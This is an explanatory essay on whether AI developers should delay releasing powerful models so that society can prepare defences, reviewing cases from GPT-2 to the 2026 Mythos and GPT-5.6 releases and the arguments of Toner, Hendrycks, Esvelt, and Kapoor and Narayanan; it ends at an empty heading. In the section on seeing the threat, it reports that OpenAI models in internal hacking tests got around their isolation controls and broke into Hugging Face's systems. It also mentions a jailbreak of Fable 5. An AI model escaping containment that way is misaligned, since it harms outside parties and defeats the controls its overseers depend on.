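# Delaying AI Model Release to Give Society Time to Prepare

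## Two reasons to wait: learning about a model and preparing for it

Since 2019, some AI developers have held back trained models for weeks or months because they feared that people would use them to do harm, such as by mass-producing disinformation or breaking into computer systems. In June 2026, the US government also began to press for such delays. A developer may wait to find out how dangerous its model is. Or it may already understand the danger well enough and want to give others time to build defences, such as by repairing software that the model could help criminals attack.

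Most of the dispute is about delays meant to let others prepare. Critics argue that defences mature only once a capability is widely used, so a delay mainly postpones the work. One compromise is to give selected defenders the model before the public gets it. The AI company Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

### What a developer can hold back

A language model consists mostly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. A developer can instead offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers while users send requests over the internet.

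How much a developer can correct after release depends on whether it hosts the model or lets people download it. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that the developer of a hosted model can vet users, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. The developer can't do this with a model that people have downloaded, and users can retrain their copies to do things it deliberately left out. Withholding part of the release may not help much. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane notes that users could find substitutes for that code online.

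Staged release falls between full release and none. A developer makes a model available in steps, by size, audience or date. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between steps is for work that lowers the risk, such as monitoring for malicious users and researching possible harms. These intervals have no standard length, and a developer cannot always keep to the plan. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

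While public release is delayed, the developer can still use the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, dates Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos to 24 February of that year, months before the public could use anything comparable. The essay raises the concern that a widening gap between the models inside and outside companies leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology. If that is right, it is one of the drawbacks of waiting, as is making users go without the model's benefits.

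### One question that separates the two rationales

The learning rationale for delaying release is that evidence that arrives in the meantime may change the developer's decision. The preparation rationale is that defences people build in the meantime will reduce the harm that release does. One way to tell which rationale applies is to ask whether waiting would still be worthwhile if the developer already knew the exact risk. It would not be if the aim was to learn, because there would be nothing left to find out, but it might be if the aim was to prepare.

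Preparation can justify delaying a release even if the developer learns nothing about the model in the meantime. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that releasing a model today would bring society 150 of benefit and 100 of harm. Six months of defensive work would cut the harm to 40, but the delay itself would lose society 30. Everyone knows these figures from the start. Releasing now yields 150 − 100 = 50, while waiting yields 150 − 40 − 30 = 80. Waiting is better because the defences remove 60 of harm, which is more than the 30 lost to the delay.

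But that 60 depends on people the developer does not control. If nobody does the defensive work, the harm stays at 100 and waiting yields 150 − 100 − 30 = 20, which is less than the 50 from releasing at once. Suppose defenders do the work with probability *p* and otherwise do none of it. Waiting is then worth 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 50 only if *p* is greater than one half, so on these numbers a developer should wait only if it thinks defenders are more likely than not to do the work.

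Now consider a model whose release is worth 80 and whose harm is either 0 or 200, with equal chances. A six-month test would reveal which, at a delay cost of 30 whatever the result. Here the three options come out as follows:

- Releasing now is worth 80 minus an expected harm of 100, or −20.
- Never releasing is worth 0.
- Waiting for the test is worth 10. The developer releases the model if the harm is 0 and shelves it if the harm is 200, so it can expect half of 80, less the 30.

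Waiting is better here only because the developer doesn't know what the test will show. If it did, it would release or shelve the model immediately. The result must also be able to change the developer's decision. A developer that will release the model whatever the result can expect −20 − 30 = −50, and would do better not to wait for the test.

The learning example assumes that release is final, which is true of open weights. Under hosted access, a developer could release the model and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Say it manages this after a tenth of the harm (20 units) has occurred and before any benefit has arrived. Releasing now then has an expected value of half of 80 minus half of 20, or 30, which is better than waiting for the test. Withdrawing the model works for harms that build up gradually, as spam does, but would help little if the first sign of trouble were an epidemic.

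The two rationales call for different rules about when to stop waiting. A developer that is waiting to learn about its model can stop once it has the result, or once no plausible result would change its decision. A developer that is waiting for others to prepare should continue for as long as the harm prevented by another month of defensive work outweighs the downsides of another month's delay. To judge that, it has to look at how many organisations have repaired their systems and how fast the rest are progressing, which it can't learn from testing the model.

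Learning and preparing also depend on different people. Company staff, or a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, can do much of the learning in secret. Preparation can hardly be done in secret, because the software maintainers, banks or hospitals concerned have to know at least roughly what is coming, and they need the staff and money to respond.

A failure to prepare is also easier to miss than a failure to learn about the model. A developer knows when a test gives no clear answer, although a misleading answer is worse. But a delay for preparation can fail even when everything inside the company goes to plan. If defenders do little during a six-month delay, release does as much harm as it would have at the start. The delay can also fail because a rival releases an equally capable model in the third month, when the defences are half built.

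### Waiting for safeguards

Developers often give another reason for delay, the safeguard rationale, which is easy to confuse with preparation. Here the developer waits until it has built protections into the model or the service around it. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block some of them.

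Waiting for safeguards can be worthwhile even when the risk is certain, so the question about known risk does not distinguish it from preparation. The same fall in harm from 100 to 40 could come from the developer's own engineers. The two differ in who does the work and how far the protection reaches. A company can build safeguards without anyone outside it having to act, and it can measure its own progress, but the safeguards cover only one model. A repaired flaw in a bank's software stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses, while a classifier on one company's service does not stop someone using another company's model. Safeguards are weaker still when a model's weights are open because, as Shevlane points out, users can retrain the model. Even on a hosted service, people find "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that get past the protections.

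### The reasons that developers and officials have given

*Beware delaying public deployment* treats several delays of 2026 as a single strategy, in which a developer tests a model and keeps it from the public until it passes. The developers' stated reasons were more mixed, and more than once included time to prepare for the model. Those reasons may not be the whole truth, since companies also have commercial motives, but they are the best available guide to why each model was delayed. No developer publicly committed to releasing a model once outside defenders had reached a given state of readiness.

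OpenAI's GPT-2 is the oldest and best documented of these cases. It was a language model trained to predict the next word of web text, and its largest version could write passages that stayed coherent for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold this version because it feared people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months.

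| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper; kept back the dataset, the training code and the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes; shared the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models, and a report on its findings |
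| November | 1.5 billion | Published code and the full model's weights, partly to help others detect its output |

OpenAI's reasons for the delay shifted. In February it mostly wanted time, reasoning that holding the model back would initially limit the number of organisations able to reproduce it and give the AI community longer to discuss the implications. That is closer to preparation than to learning, although discussion alone does not protect against misuse. By May OpenAI was describing staged release as a chance to assess the models and evaluate the effects of each stage, which is learning, while its partners worked on "societal preparedness". Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), also presents the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay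 as serving both purposes, giving time to test for bias and time for society to adapt and prepare for misuse.

OpenAI was most explicit in August about waiting in order to learn. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and OpenAI wrote that results of this kind made it more cautious about release. Meanwhile, withholding the model was becoming less useful because others were building similar ones. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

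OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, so it may have found no reason to change its plan. But OpenAI also acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its timetable to give the field a test case of a full staged release. Setting a precedent is a respectable aim, but it is separate from learning about GPT-2 or preparing for it, and it would have justified the same date whatever condition the defences were in.

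OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, and the delay to that release was simpler. In July, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and said that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. The learning rationale applies naturally here because OpenAI could not reverse the release.

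Anthropic had different reasons for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and for giving selected defenders early access to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, it had not released the model because no company had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It gave defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could prepare, because other companies would soon have equally capable models and might release them without such safeguards. Anthropic's condition for a general release is consistent with the delay being for safeguards rather than preparation. The release would come once the company had stronger safeguards, and Anthropic did not specify an amount of software that had to be repaired first. Eighteen days after the update, it released Claude Fable 5, a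 model of the same class with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, three days after that launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Because Fable 5 was already public, this was a recall rather than a delayed release. A recall was feasible because Anthropic hosted the model; if the weights had been open, Anthropic could not have switched off copies that others had downloaded.

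The official reasons for the ban emerged piecemeal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter lacked specific details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) cited an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more measured when he restored some access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the models' risks and that these efforts had "yielded significant progress".

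That progress consisted largely of better safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security problems proactively and address them, according to DW's account of another letter from Lutnick. The reasons for the controls all concerned safeguards, and Anthropic disputed them because its tests showed that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the reported jailbreak.

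The government acted before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director's office asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small set of approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of adequate safeguards. Reuters described the officials' aim as identifying threats before wide deployment. The officials' reported reasons thus combined ensuring safeguards with learning about the model, as did OpenAI's own reasons. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and said the preview would also test whether the safeguards obstructed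 legitimate work. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the norm, partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders.

The restricted preview began on 26 June, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whether the government had imposed anything is disputed. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies need no permission to release a model and that the government grants none. This is consistent with the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which rules out mandatory licensing and provides for a voluntary framework instead.

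That order also provides for preparation. It directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Developers and the government are to choose trusted partners who will receive powerful models early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government may have exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days before those partners get it. The order does not specify how long the partners will have the model before the public does, which is when they would make the repairs.

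## The view that delay buys time to build defences

Those who want developers to wait while others prepare usually accept that the dangerous capability will eventually spread. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, starts from this premise in her April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that society cannot stop such a capability from spreading without intolerable surveillance, but can use the time before it spreads to protect itself.

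Toner shares most of the alarm about AI misuse. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that society has no reliable way to stop them. A single attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore keep the models out of circulation indefinitely.

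### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Each year's best AI model costs more to train than the previous year's. But once a developer reaches a certain level of performance, the cost of matching it falls as hardware and training methods improve. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

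*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example of falling training costs. By one estimate, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, the cost would have been about $46,000 in 2024 and $4,600 in 2026. By the time Bernardi and colleagues were writing, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

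Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are the most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. Regulators who care about the frontier can concentrate on the few organisations that own enormous computing clusters, but those who care about a fixed capability have more people to watch every year. Chip export controls, for example, might limit how many countries can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they are useless against someone with only eight.

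Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help make a bioweapon stays dangerous after better models overtake it. Other worries concern the frontier, such as the worry that safety work is falling behind capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that this worry lay behind the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". Toner's argument against indefinite restriction does not apply to proposals like Amodei's.

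Helen Toner compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can restrict the bomb because it takes a lot of highly enriched uranium, which only specialised plants can produce. If engineers kept finding ways to build one with less uranium and less enrichment, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a few acres of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would intrude on more people and stop fewer of the dangerous ones. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Toner cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had matched American models within months and at a lower price.

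Some security agencies seem to have reached a similar view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

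### The adaptation buffer

Toner complains that opponents of restrictions often stop there, although the danger remains. She proposes instead making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people know that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. The buffer starts with a clear forecast, which may come before any model has the capability. In 2025, Toner thought it had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help of that kind.

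One way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast earlier, and Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task such as making a bioweapon. The other is to postpone wide availability. Toner supports "limited, targeted" measures to do this, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while openly available equivalents follow months or years later.

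If experts can see in January that a capability is coming, a leading model has it in July, and anyone can download a model with it the following July, the buffer is 18 months. Forecasting the capability three months earlier or delaying wide availability by three months would lengthen the buffer to 21 months. The earlier forecast is better if it is accurate, because delay holds up innovations that could save lives, as Lawfare noted in a 2026 article that applied Toner's idea to Claude Mythos.

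Toner does not define exactly how many people must have a capability before it counts as widely available. This threshold matters to a company deciding whether to hold back a hosted model. Holding it back lengthens the buffer only if attackers would otherwise have got the capability from that model, or if its release would have helped other developers catch up. If attackers can already get an equivalent elsewhere, the buffer has ended.

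She offers some examples of how to use the time, with the warning that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity:

- Against cyberattacks, governments could teach infrastructure operators about the coming threats and help them to rework their security. They could encourage companies to build the best available AI into defensive software before attackers get equivalent models. They could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.
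- Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for DNA and other key materials, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and expand the monitoring of disease.

Many of these measures don't involve AI at all. Toner thinks debates over whether AI helps attackers or defenders more are too narrow, because much depends on how well ordinary institutions work, such as how early the FBI detects a plot. Even when AI helps, the most advanced model may matter less than a finished product that a water treatment plant's staff can use.

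Toner expects a dangerous transition period in cybersecurity, even if AI eventually makes it safe. A common objection to delay is that it is unnecessary because AI will favour defenders. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that this may be true in the long run, for instance if AI makes it practical to prove mathematically that software is free of certain flaws, but that a teenager in a basement could use a new model for an attack long before thousands of infrastructure operators had updated their old code. This lag is perhaps the best reason to want a delay, because extra time directly addresses it.

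Toner acknowledges that the approach could fail if the buffer is too short or the defences are too hard to put in place. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to respond. If AI advances very fast, society might face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, and Toner is not optimistic about how that would go. She also excludes from her argument the danger that people lose control of AI systems, because humanity has long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than it is.

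### Where defenders can intervene

Toner sketches some examples of what society could do with the time, and Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to work it out. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

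"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five steps: a capability is developed, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Controls on AI models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three by helping society avoid the dangerous use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. A criminal uses AI to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secret designs and sell them to a foreign state. There are three points at which others could intervene:

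- **Avoid.** The company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The state could make punishment likely enough to put the criminal off.
- **Defend.** The messages arrive, but employees have learned to recognise them and software warns about suspicious ones. Few people can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy.** The criminal gets in, but some of the documents on the server are deliberate fakes. The government also gives employees reasons not to work for the foreign state, which might need their unwritten knowledge to make use of the designs.

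None of this requires the company to know which model the criminal used, and most of it would also help against a human writer. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account by Bernardi, applies the same scheme to financial scams. Better spam filters would be a defence, and insurance for victims would be a remedy.

In this framework, holding back a model directly affects only how far a capability spreads, but it can give people time to strengthen the later protections, which is why Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release. They describe preparation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. A delay that covers only the first two steps informs people about the risk without making them safer.

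The historical evidence that society adapts is strong, but little of it shows people adapting in advance. AI Resilience points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But deaths had been rising for decades by then, so the example is better evidence that people respond to harm than that they anticipate it. In a closer parallel, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws became widespread, which at least shows that a forecast can prompt defensive work.

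### Delay, detect, defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), published before ChatGPT was released, the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a similar strategy for dealing with the spread of knowledge about viruses. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from its published genome. They did not know which viruses could start a pandemic, but some research projects aimed to find and publish that information, and a published genome, like open model weights, cannot be recalled.

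Skills in biology spread much as AI capabilities do, though more slowly. Esvelt cites research finding that other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within a year, undergraduates within five years and high-school students within 12 or 13.

Delay comes first in his three-part plan because he doubts that anything else would stop the most dangerous people. The threat of retaliation can deter a state, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, wants mass death for its own sake. He proposes a treaty against research that identifies pandemic viruses, liability for those whose work leads to a catastrophe, and universal screening of DNA orders. He estimates that screening alone could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, although in 2022 buyers could easily find suppliers outside the industry group that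 screened orders.

Detection would rely on sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, rather than testing for known diseases. Monitoring air travellers this way might cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For defence, Esvelt wants comfortable, reliable respirators for the workers who supply food, water, power and healthcare. He estimates that these workers make up a seventh of the population and that stockpiling and distributing the equipment would cost less than $300 per person. He also hopes to install germicidal lights that would remove over 90% of airborne and surface pathogens in seconds. The lights appeared harmless to people, but studies of their safety and effectiveness were still under way.

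Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that these defences must be ready before an attack, because even a vaccine developed and approved in 100 days would come too late. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A virus released at several airports at once would spread faster.

Esvelt also says when the delay should end, which no AI developer did in the releases of 2019 to 2026. He would restrict access until reliable methods of containing pandemic viruses are available worldwide. Officials could check progress by counting respirators and testing whether the monitoring network detects a new virus. But the condition is so demanding that the delay could last many years, and Esvelt's plan depends on holding back knowledge for that long.

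### The case for keeping the capability out of reach

Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want states to keep AI that could cause mass death away from terrorists, as states do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Toner understands them to mean that states should do this indefinitely.

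Hendrycks and colleagues propose a plan with three parts. States would license sales of advanced chips, track where the chips go and possibly have the chips disable themselves if smugglers move them. Developers would protect their model weights from theft by terrorists and insiders, but not by the most capable states, because the researchers think that would be impractical. Companies would put safeguards on their services and check customers' identities, so that a genuine virologist could still get help that an unverified user could not. The researchers also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

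They want a technology to spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if criminals might use it. They would restrict a technology when attackers have the advantage and the possible harm is catastrophic, and they believe both conditions hold for engineered diseases and for attacks on infrastructure.

Their reply to Toner is most persuasive here. A buffer is of little use if no defence will be ready when it ends. Cures take longer to develop than new threats, and many viruses still have none. Infrastructure software can go unpatched for years or decades ("patch lag") because the system has to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model too early, it cannot undo the mistake.

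But Hendrycks and colleagues do not have an equally good answer to the falling cost of a fixed capability. They support controlling chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. That correlation shows that computing power matters, but not that the amount needed for a given capability stays the same, and Toner's argument depends on that amount falling. If a power station needs 20 years to replace its software, denying attackers the capability for that long may be no more realistic than replacing the software in two years.

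Some defences also work without a cure or a patch. A respirator protects its wearer against a virus for which there is no vaccine. A hospital with its own generator can keep working after an attack on the grid, and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues would class these last two as remedies. These measures would not prevent every death, but they can be in place sooner than a complete overhaul of the country's infrastructure.

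The two camps may be closer in practice than their language suggests. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. She favours this too. The two camps still disagree about what should happen if the delay ends before the defences are ready.

### What the case depends on

A delay reduces harm through preparation only if somebody can foresee the threat, a defence against it exists, there is enough time to put the defence in place, and somebody uses that time. Even if each condition has an 80% chance of holding when the others do, all four hold only about 41% of the time. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, waiting was worthwhile only if the defensive work was more likely than not to happen, so at 41% the developer should not wait.

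Foreseeing the threat means knowing enough to choose a defence. A hospital could not work out what to buy from a warning that AI will become "dangerous". Evidence that a model can find flaws in a particular type of software is more useful, because the software's maintainers would then know where to look. Withholding a model can make it harder to choose a defence, because outsiders can't easily check what the developer says about the model. Lawfare raised this problem with Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

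Whether a defence exists depends on the threat. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted on AI and biology favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on models, screening of DNA orders, and preparations to limit the damage if prevention failed. Many thought it was already possible to reduce the risk meaningfully.

Time to prepare may be especially scarce in cybersecurity. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a UK government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that pace they grow eightfold in a year, up from a little under threefold. An organisation that spends a year preparing for one model could finish just as attackers get a much stronger one.

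Even ample time does not produce defences by itself. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They blame failures of this kind on poor communication, weak institutions and a lack of coordination between countries. Aspen Digital reviewed the months after the Mythos announcement and found that AI had sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair. Toner herself says that using a buffer well would take several large and urgent projects for each threat. She agreed with her interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution that society had done very little since the last pandemic to prepare for another.

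## The view that defences mature only after wide release

If most organisations ignore a warning, giving them longer to act on it may achieve little. Some critics of delay go further and claim that defences mature only once a dangerous capability is widely available.

People support this claim with four arguments that they often run together:

- **Incentive.** Organisations do not pay for protection against a threat they cannot see.
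- **Material.** Defenders need the model, or samples of its output, to build and test countermeasures.
- **Breadth.** Many independent defenders find and fix weaknesses that a chosen few would miss.
- **Continuity.** Frequent small releases let society adjust, while a long delay ends in a large jump.

Not all of these are reasons to release a model to the public. For example, a defender who needs a model to test a countermeasure can have access to it without a public release.

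### Seeing the threat

The incentive argument is older than today's AI. In computer security, supporters of full disclosure publish the software flaws they find instead of leaving the maker to fix them quietly. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that flaws are hard to keep secret and that public knowledge of them pushes programmers to improve the code. Patching records can show whether software makers do fix publicised flaws faster.

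*Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that full public release makes society more aware of what AI models can do. It cites the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which there is no effective response, partly because only one company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress.

But people can also learn of a threat without a release. In 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that August that he had since spoken to many organisations, and that they knew they had to improve their security at unprecedented speed. An accident in testing had alarmed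 them, rather than a product launch, though Brockman's account is weak evidence that they will pay for better security, since he was describing conversations and his company sells security tools.

A release date might also create some of the incentive before release. A hospital that knows a model will become public on 1 March has a deadline, whereas one that hears only that the developer is holding the model back for now can put off the work. The incentive argument therefore counts more against open-ended delays than against delays with a fixed end.

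Seeing a threat also doesn't give anyone the means to deal with it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are poorly defended now. Many of these lack staff and money, which a public release would not provide.

### Working with the model

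Researchers who published language models soon after GPT-2 relied heavily on the material argument. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, because they thought imitating a malicious user would help them guard against one. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that he later defended the immediate release of his own team's model by saying that the models were dangerous, so researchers needed access to develop protections.

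The argument holds for defences that depend on the model's output or abilities. Developers need examples of machine-written articles to train a detector, and software maintainers need the model if they want to use it to search for flaws. Many other defences need neither, including the screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, as do Toner and Esvelt. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from nuclear weapons, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

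Even where defenders need the model, the argument supports only giving more defenders access to it. Grover's developers published their code, but for several months they gave the larger model's weights only to researchers who emailed to ask for them. This gave researchers the material for defensive work without a full release. It would not be enough if the developers did not know who needed the weights, or if researchers who could help never thought to ask, but the problem would then be that too few defenders had the model.

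### Many defenders instead of a chosen few

The breadth argument is the best of the four arguments for public release. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue that the world will be safer if power is widely distributed, because more people can then help build what society needs to withstand and recover from disruption. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that public release lets a wider range of defenders guard against misuse. It guesses that giving a model only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public release, but it does not measure the difference.

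Suppose that each defender has a 5% chance of noticing a particular software flaw. If they search independently, at least one of 20 defenders will find it 64% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly will. But defenders who run the same model on the same code will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so adding more of them could help much less.

Wide release helps more when each defender has something different to protect. Brockman used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. Many were probably harmless alone, but an attacker might have combined them. Selected partners were not going to inspect this website, or the private network of every small hospital. The owners have to do that themselves, and most would never qualify for a restricted programme.

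Such owners need a service they can use, which doesn't require access to the weights. A hosted model could reach them while the developer continued to block dangerous requests. Anyone who argues for open weights because they would reach more defenders has to show that defenders need to alter the model, or to run it on their own machines because their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. In its cybersecurity plan of April 2026, OpenAI wrote of "democratizing access" to defensive tools, but for trusted actors, which is well short of open weights.

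Advocates of openness sometimes also argue that, however defences mature, there is little point in withholding a model that others can easily replicate. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They believed this made partial publication futile. If they were right, the adaptation buffer for GPT-2 had already ended, no matter how well defenders could prepare in advance.

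### How far Kapoor and Narayanan support the claim

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most restrictions on AI releases, which can easily make them look like supporters of the exposure claim. Instead of such restrictions, they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their best historical example is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. These tools have long outperformed unaided humans, and anyone can download them. They became a core part of defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing than attackers did.

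This example supports the breadth argument by showing that open access to a tool for finding flaws can eventually strengthen defence. It does not show that defence would have been weaker if defenders had received the tools a few months before everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers gained a large advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action to improve cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the damage.

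Their view of delay is closer to Toner's than to the exposure claim, because it does not require defences to wait for release. They write that voluntary evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. They also want biological defences in place now. But they object that restrictions gain at most a few months, because open-weight models are only that far behind. Like Toner, they expect that longer delays would require increasingly intrusive powers. If a cheaper way of training models then defeated the restrictions, a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

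### Small steps and large jumps

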